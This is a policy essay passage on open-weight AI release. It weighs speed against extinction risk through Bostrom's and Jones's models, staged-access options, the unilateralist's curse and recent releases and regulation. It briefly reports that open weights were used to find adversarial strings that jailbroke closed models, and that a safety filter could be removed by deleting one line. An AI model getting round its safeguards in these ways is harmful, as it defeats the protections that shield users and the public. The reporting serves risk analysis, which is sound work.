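0.75% × 0.5 ≈ 0.37%

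of everyone alive. Now suppose openness also adds to the risk that AI kills everybody. If the added risk is 0.37 percentage points, the expected number of deaths is also 31 million, and people alive today break even. At one percentage point, the expected deaths are 83 million and openness is a bad bargain for them.

AI might not end ordinary deaths even if it goes well. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the expected number of lives saved halves, and so does the break-even risk. The result is different if we count years of life. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Extinction then costs mostly the hoped-for centuries, so a lower chance of getting them reduces the loss as well as the gain:

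| Chance that AI ends ordinary deaths | Break-even added risk, counting lives | Break-even added risk, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 points | 0.37 points |
| 50% | 0.19 points | 0.36 points |
| 10% | 0.04 points | 0.30 points |

A smaller medical advance lowers the break-even further. If AI gives each person only ten more years, the people who survive because it arrives earlier gain ten years each, while everyone loses about 50 years if humanity goes extinct. The break-even is then about 0.07 points. If AI doesn't lengthen life but makes it twice as good, everyone gets six more months of that better life, and the break-even is about 0.6 points.

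All these figures are below one percentage point, whereas adding a third hostile team raised the risk of disaster by 17 points in the race model's illustrative example. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has good reason to oppose openness if its only benefit is speed and it makes the race even slightly more dangerous.

### What they could gain from wider sharing

People alive today may gain more from AI's benefits being shared widely than from those benefits arriving sooner. Bostrom suggested in a footnote that closer competition is easier to defend on the person-affecting view, because it makes wide sharing more likely. If a future civilisation is enormously rich, a small share of its resources may be nearly as good for one person as a large share, and far better than nothing.

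Suppose half the people now alive would get the 1,400 years if one company controlled the technology, and 55% would if several did. The others would live out their ordinary 40 years. Having several companies would then raise the average from 720 years to 788, so people alive today would break even at an added extinction risk of about 8.6 percentage points. That is more than 20 times the added risk that six months of extra speed would justify.

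The five-point improvement is hypothetical, and openness may not produce it, because chip owners could still keep most of the benefits. But the example shows where supporters of openness who care most about living people should focus their argument.

### Counting everyone who might live

*Astronomical Waste* estimates how much is lost, on the impersonal view, by delaying space settlement. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. Every second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives.

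Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although this looks like an argument for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by his reasoning, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

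Six months is a twenty-millionth of ten million years, so the added risk at which openness breaks even falls to 0.00000005 percentage points. That is more than seven million times lower than the figure for people now alive.

Faster AI development could still help on the impersonal view if it reduced other existential risks. Bostrom suggested that superintelligence might end the dangers from nuclear war, engineered organisms and advanced nanotechnology. If these carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year, ending them six months earlier lowers the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. But less time to prepare makes AI itself more dangerous, so he considered the overall effect of speed uncertain.

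With these assumptions, if speed were the only benefit, openness would be better on both views if it added less than 0.05 points of risk and worse on both if it added more than 0.37, so the choice of view would matter only between those figures. Nobody can estimate the effect of a release that precisely, so arguing about whether it adds one point or none is usually more important than arguing about moral philosophy.

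### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models a gain that these sums leave out, higher incomes. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, so society should eventually stop using AI.

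How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, society should use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling, with what economists call a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

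A second model treats extinction as a one-off risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion near 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

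With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk. On Jones's scale, an average American's welfare is already 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited consumption adds a seventh of the maximum, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%. Longer lives justify much more risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

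Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on which benefits the model assumes AI brings. If AI brings only unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as society stops discounting the future. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

The second result and *Astronomical Waste* seem to conflict because they compare different choices. Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, in which case later generations would never get its benefits. Bostrom compares having it sooner with having it later, and people in the distant future get the benefits either way. Openness mainly affects when AI arrives, so Jones's high figures can't justify accepting a 20% or 90% risk for the sake of an open release.

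Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety work and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In a corrected version of Houlden's code, waiting is the better choice in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, found strong reasons for caution even when he gave no value to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person. Most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the risk from AI, and the recommended share in his main case is 15.8%.

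At the same value of life, reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth roughly ten dollars per American, or about 3.4 billion dollars for the country. That is nearly three times Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open-weight models saved their users worldwide in 2025, so caution about openness can be worth more than those savings even if it reduces extinction risk only very slightly.

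### Bostrom's timing paper

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about what would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Since success would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once beats never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

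If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Like Jones's figures, these compare AI with no AI at all.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting lets researchers make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In the paper's basic model, if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. When it starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately. The best delay is also short if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the safety work is soon done.

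These delays are probably too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years, the model assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year from the start. The actual figure is 0.75%, because most people alive today are fairly young. Putting that figure into the model's formula lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to about eleven years. The correct answer would be a little shorter, since today's population will die at a rising rate as it ages, but it would be closer to ten years than to one.

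A later version of the model assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Under this assumption, the best course is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the pause has the fewest bad side effects when the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take it. If openness has reduced that lead to a few weeks, the developer can't pause for months this way. So even someone who cares only about living people and wants AI soon has a reason to oppose openness by the leading developers in the final stage.

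People alive today also differ in how much they would gain from an earlier launch. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would accept an added extinction risk of about 5 percentage points to get the AI six months earlier. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, with a yearly risk of about 0.07%, would accept only 0.035 points. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.

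### Replies to the timing paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected to leaving out future generations and almost everything living people want besides long, pleasant lives. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit similarly noted, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

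Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he regards the person-affecting view as only one possible part of a more complex view, and thought it worth finding out what that part implies. This is a fair defence of the research, but it means that quoting the 97% as his advice on what to do would misrepresent him.

Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. A defender answered that people act as if they care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants. Both observations can be true, because people may neglect the far future in practice and still think extinction much worse than the sum of the deaths.

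The arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die, and Bostrom says in a footnote that his formula covers both. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life, so evidently many people care about more than the average length of life. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his model and says treating extinction as worse could make its recommendations more cautious.

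### Positions in between

We can place many intermediate views on the same scale by asking what share of the value at stake disappears with each year of delay. Multiplying that share by half a year gives the break-even risk for six months. The figures below assume that nearly all the value comes after advanced AI arrives and then continues at a steady rate:

| Whose welfare counts | Lost per year of delay | Break-even for six months |
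|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.75% | 0.37 points |
| Everyone, discounted by 3% a year | 3% | 1.5 points |
| Everyone, discounted by 1% a year | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Everyone, discounted by 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Everyone for a billion years, no discount | 0.0000001% | 0.00000005 points |

Discounting means giving benefits less weight the later they come. A discount rate of 1% or more a year makes someone who counts all future people more willing to take risks for speed than someone who counts only the living. In Bostrom's timing models, however, discounting favours a later launch if AI only lengthens life, because the added centuries count for little, but an earlier one if AI also makes life much better.

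The usual objection to discounting welfare itself is that it is arbitrary. At a rate of 1% a year, a death in 1,000 years counts for about one 23,000th as much as a death today. A better reason for a discount is that future people may never exist. If humanity faced an unavoidable 0.1% risk of extinction every year from other causes, its expected future would be about 1,000 years instead of a billion, and the break-even would be 0.05 points.

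Some people accept duties to their children and grandchildren but not to the inhabitants of distant galaxies. If about 130 million people are born each year, the next century will add 13 billion to the 8.3 billion already alive. A six-month speedup would still save 31 million people, but extinction would now mean the loss of 21 billion lives, so the break-even increase in extinction risk falls from 0.37 to about 0.15 percentage points. This calculation counts never being born as a loss. Someone who thinks we owe the next generations a decent world if they exist, but don't owe them existence, would keep the break-even at 0.37 points but give more weight to lasting tyranny or the permanent spread of a weapon.

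Doubts about enormous futures, such as whether people will ever settle other stars, are harder to turn into numbers. But even a 1% chance of a billion-year future is worth ten million years on average, and the break-even remains far below a thousandth of a point. One can escape this conclusion only by refusing to let small chances of huge outcomes decide everything. Häggström cares about future generations, but he has long felt uneasy about politicians taking such calculations literally. He quotes Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times the value of a million lives. A government that accepted this claim could use it to excuse almost any policy.

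### Consent and irreversible choices

Häggström also criticised Bostrom's timing paper for saying nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He acknowledges that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Even a majority's consent would be hard to obtain, but governments could at least ask their citizens.

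People who don't exist yet can't consent to a model being released or withheld, so their lack of consent can't be a complete objection to releasing it. Parents face a similar problem with a baby, and usually try to avoid choices that the child couldn't later undo. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a decision to withhold them for another year usually can.

Releasing a model can't be undone, which gives a developer a reason to wait while it finds out how dangerous a new model is. That reason is weaker when a comparable model is already free to download. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because people die who might have lived, and a small group with secret AI might use the time to entrench itself in power.

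### What looks good on both views

Most open knowledge probably benefits future people less than it seems to. A person living in 2100 gains almost nothing from a training method published in 2027 if somebody else would have published it by 2029. They gain more from records that would otherwise disappear, such as the data and logs behind an early model or an honest account of an accident. A company may delete these or go bankrupt, and no later researcher can recreate them. Dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for a new virus, would also pass to every later generation.

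Norms of sharing may outlast the particular findings shared. Bostrom thought that openness now could create such a norm, or commitments that are hard to abandon, making developers more likely to share more advanced AI later. Future people would benefit if this spread the advantages of that AI widely, but they would face a more dangerous race to develop AI if developers also shared the means to build it before anyone could control it.

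Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was plausibly good on both views. A method for preventing AI from escaping control protects everyone now alive and whatever future they might have, and publishing it need not delay AI's benefits. Openness about goals and governance helps outsiders support projects whose aims many people share. It can also build trust between rivals, which makes them less likely to neglect safety. The main reservation is that some safety techniques also speed up the race between developers, as training with human feedback did.

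He was less sure about capability information, which helps people prepare but may alarm rivals. The two views are most likely to conflict over the science and code behind the most advanced systems. Sharing these could benefit people alive today sooner and more widely, but it could also slightly increase the risk of losing everything that might come later.

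## Choosing how far to open, when, and who decides

A developer who can't tell whether sharing an advanced system would do more good than harm can still share part of it, share it with a few people, or share it later. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that a model need not be fully open or fully closed. They recommended that developers first work out why they want to publish a model, then look for a less risky way to achieve the same aim.

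### Between secrecy and full release

| Option | Benefits that survive | Harms the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access for selected users | Chosen defenders or specialists can use the model first | Most misuse, unless a user passes on access or a thief takes the weights |
| A paid service | Anyone who can pay and whom the developer accepts can use the model | Misuse that the developer notices, because it can filter requests, ban customers or withdraw the model |
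| Research access | Outsiders can test the model and sometimes change it or look inside | Much the same as for a service, unless researchers hold copies that could leak |
| Delayed weights | Everything that weights offer, but later | Misuse during the delay, but almost none afterwards |
| Weights alone | Private use, adaptation, a choice of hosts, and study of the finished model | Very little, apart from abilities the developer left out during training |
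| Weights, code and data | All of these, plus tracing behaviour back to the training data | Even less, because outsiders can more easily rebuild the model without its limits |

The largest loss of control comes when outsiders get their own copy of the weights. Until then, every request passes through the developer's computers. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can inspect the data they use, but not the data people use to fine-tune a downloaded copy. Removing a safety filter is even easier than fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues reported that users of the image model Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting one line of code. The model's developer later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

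Publishing one model can also make others less safe. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### How well the alternatives work

Seger and colleagues examined three aims of open source: letting outsiders check a model, speeding up useful progress, and spreading control over AI. To get outside checks, a company can pay members of the public to report faults. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, offering prizes worth 20,000 dollars in total. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed little that its own testers had missed. Some dangerous abilities appear only after fine-tuning, so testers may need to change the model as well as prompt it.

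Developers can share a model's weights with vetted researchers. Meta did this with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked and spread online about a week later. A hidden fingerprint in each copy could help a developer trace a leak, but not reverse it. It is safer to give researchers remote access that lets them examine and change the model while it stays on the developer's computers.

But whoever controls the connection also influences the research. Seger and colleagues warned of "independence by permissions", in which researchers can reach their own conclusions but the developer decides what they may examine. For example, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's assessment. Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access, so that developers can't favour friendly researchers.

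Open weights help people find new uses for a model more than they advance the frontier, because few outsiders have enough chips to build a better one. A closed developer can let others connect their own software to its model after reviewing each connection. This allows some experimentation, but anyone with an unusual idea needs the developer's permission.

Spreading control over AI is harder to achieve without open release, partly because "spreading control" can mean several things. Open weights let more people take part in development but do little to give the public a say in what the leading companies build next. To address this, Seger and colleagues suggested citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, or a trust that holds a "golden share" in a company on the public's behalf and can use it to outvote all other shares. They also noted that people can benefit from a system without using it. For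 example, a laboratory could keep tight control of a drug-discovery program that is also good at designing poisons, while making the resulting medicines widely available.

These alternatives could replace much of what open weights offer to safety testers and voters, but they would do little for a dissident who needs a model her government can't monitor, or a company that fears losing its supplier. Open weights help them mainly because the developer can't interfere, which also makes misuse hard to stop.

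### Releases that cannot be recalled

Developers of ordinary software can fix some mistakes after release because most users want the repaired version. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so the people most likely to misuse that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

Suppose a developer is unsure whether a model will bring a net benefit of 5 units a month or a net harm of 20, and nobody else will publish a comparable model for a year. If the developer offers the model as a service, it can see the harm after one month and withdraw it. The service gains 60 units over the year if the model is good and loses 20 if it is bad. Publishing the weights also gains 60 if the model is good, but loses 240 if it is bad, because the developer cannot withdraw them. Offering the service is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model is harmful is below 75%, while publishing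 the weights is worthwhile only if that chance is below 20%.

Open weights might bring larger benefits, since more people can afford and adapt them. If they doubled the monthly benefit to 10, the limit for publishing would rise to 33%. A company might also be slow to withdraw a profitable service, and if it took six months, the limit for the service would fall to 33%. So the case for a higher bar depends on the developer watching for harm and being willing to lose money when it finds some.

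It also depends on how soon somebody else will publish a comparable model. If one will appear within a month, the developer gains nothing from being able to withdraw its own later, and both limits are 20%. The higher bar therefore matters most for a model well ahead of anything people can already download.

To apply the higher bar, testers have to examine the model in the form its worst users will have. Seger and colleagues recommended that, before release, testers remove the model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful tasks. They also thought a model too dangerous to publish now could become safe to publish later, once people had better defences.

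### Promises to stay open

A developer could publish its work while AI is fairly weak and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom saw the appeal of this plan, which might bring the early benefits of openness without the later drawbacks. But one main reason for openness is to prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes doesn't credibly promise to share those benefits by being open today.

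OpenAI and Meta have since shown how easily companies can change their policies on releasing models. Nobody can take back the Llama weights that Meta published, but publishing them didn't oblige Meta to release the weights of its later model, Muse Spark. Bostrom also noted that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a developer that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

Companies can make more binding promises to share their gains without publishing a dangerous model. Bostrom suggested that rivals own shares in one another, so that each gains if another succeeds. Seger and colleagues mentioned a windfall clause, in which a company commits in advance to give away profits that reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A court could enforce such a contract, though perhaps not against a company that had become more powerful than the court's government.

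### Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3

In 2026, two developers delayed wider access to models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic gave restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but briefly held back its weights for security checks. That delay probably lasted less than a month, since Lambert's timeline of open-weight models also dates GLM-5.3 to August.

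Defenders had a head start of about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This benefited the organisations in the programme first, then people who use their software and install the fixes. Anthropic benefited too, because it could demonstrate its model to large organisations while gaining a reputation for caution. It also kept the option of widening or ending access.

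Z.ai's delay helped defenders much less. Even if Z.ai had reported every flaw found by GLM-5.3 on launch day, the delay would have given the software's owners at most about a third of the customary 90 days to fix them. During the delay, Z.ai could still screen requests and decide which other companies could host the model, but it lost both kinds of control once it released the weights.

Seger and colleagues had warned that if a developer has to add many safety measures while a model is still available only as a service, people will probably misuse the weights once they are released, because users can remove those measures. Z.ai's screening systems were therefore a reason to doubt that the weights were safe to publish, even if the systems worked well on its own service.

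On the other hand, Z.ai's release helped defenders outside Project Glasswing, and even Fasano and colleagues accepted that GLM-5.3 could be useful for defence. Z.ai could have kept most of this benefit by selling the model as a service for three months while it warned software makers, and then publishing the weights. But competing Chinese models sometimes come out within weeks of each other, so Z.ai might have lost much of its market by waiting. As Seger and colleagues pointed out, a developer that releases a model in stages can lose customers to rivals unless the same rules apply to everyone.

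### The unilateralist's curse

Delaying a release also does little for the public if another developer publishes a similar model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, the group will take the step too often, because the most optimistic member decides. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who released some in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

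Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if they published it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.65,

or 65%. The same arithmetic applied to rivals who might skip safety work, but nobody in this example is reckless. They are all careful people who are right nine times out of ten.

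This calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. In practice, developers read many of the same papers and use similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If the ten developers formed two groups of five, and the members of each group always agreed, the chance would be 19%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

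Bostrom and colleagues proposed that developers share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although the evidence may be dangerous to share, and people can still disagree when they know the same facts. They also proposed that a developer could correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by supposing that it is the only one that wants to publish and asking what the others might have noticed. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should do so whenever the expected benefit is positive, but if four people could each act, each should do so only when their estimate of the benefit is larger than the typical error in such estimates.

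Another remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members remain convinced that its decision is wrong. If the ten developers voted and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%, again assuming that their mistakes are independent. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

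If only companies ready to publish could vote, the vote would exclude companies that had decided such models were too dangerous to build, as well as everyone else whom a release might harm. Bostrom and colleagues discussed a wider vote but did not settle who should be included.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If ten reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a good model, and one rejection were enough to stop it, they would block about 65% of good models.

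Bostrom and colleagues also considered the objection that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answered that we may remember the successes better than the failures, but added that the curse might have been useful when people were too reluctant to challenge authority. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

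Whether the idea of the unilateralist's curse is useful in AI depends on what other pressures developers face. The leading companies profit from secrecy, which already makes them less likely to publish their models. Companies trying to catch up often gain customers and attention by publishing, so the curse is more worrying among them.

### Who decides now

In the United States, companies still mostly decide whether to publish weights, since the federal government declined to ban open models and the new state laws mainly require disclosure. Courts could hold a developer liable for harm it should have foreseen. But Seger and colleagues noted that it can be hard to prove what caused the harm, especially when a criminal was involved, and that a lawsuit comes too late to stop a release. They wanted governments to use both liability and regulation.

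The European Union's AI Act of 2024 eases some requirements for open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation required of others, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Like California's threshold, this one can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 is well below it, even though it is more capable than the original GPT-4, which was above it. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a risky model from the market, but this won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

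China's government has the power to stop the open releases it has so far allowed, according to Webster. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the government already watches the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks hacking that threatens China's own interests is a more plausible reason.

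In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. If the final rules apply to new weights, officials could have a say before a company publishes them. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the proposal has not ended open releases.

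National rules also leave the unilateralist's curse in place between countries. If every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides what the whole world can download. If three governments each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them would approve it. That risk is lower than if ten companies decided separately, but an agreement between the governments could reduce it much further.

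### The dispute between Huang and Amodei

Companies are also trying to influence these rules. In the open letter of July 2026, 235 companies opposed broad limits on open-weight models. By October, the chief executives of Nvidia and Anthropic were disputing the issue publicly, according to a *Media Monitor* summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants more caution.

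When more companies run open models, Nvidia has more customers for its chips and depends less on a few giant buyers, some of which design their own chips. Cheap open models could force Anthropic to lower its prices. Strict rules on publishing weights would therefore help Anthropic's business and hurt Nvidia's.

Having something to gain doesn't necessarily make either company wrong. People who want an alternative to a few powerful suppliers support Huang's position, and security tests that Anthropic did not run support Amodei's. But the companies' interests are a good reason not to let either of them decide how much risk is acceptable. Seger and colleagues warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, and companies that profit from open models can use freedom and innovation in the same way.

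Anthropic has proposed requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Open-weight developers would find these tests harder to pass, because testers could fairly judge a closed model with its filters in place but would have to judge an open one without them. That difference is justified, because users can remove the filters from a downloaded model. It would matter less if developers could build models that resist harmful retraining, but *Media Monitor* mentions a recent study that found no current method could withstand every attempt.
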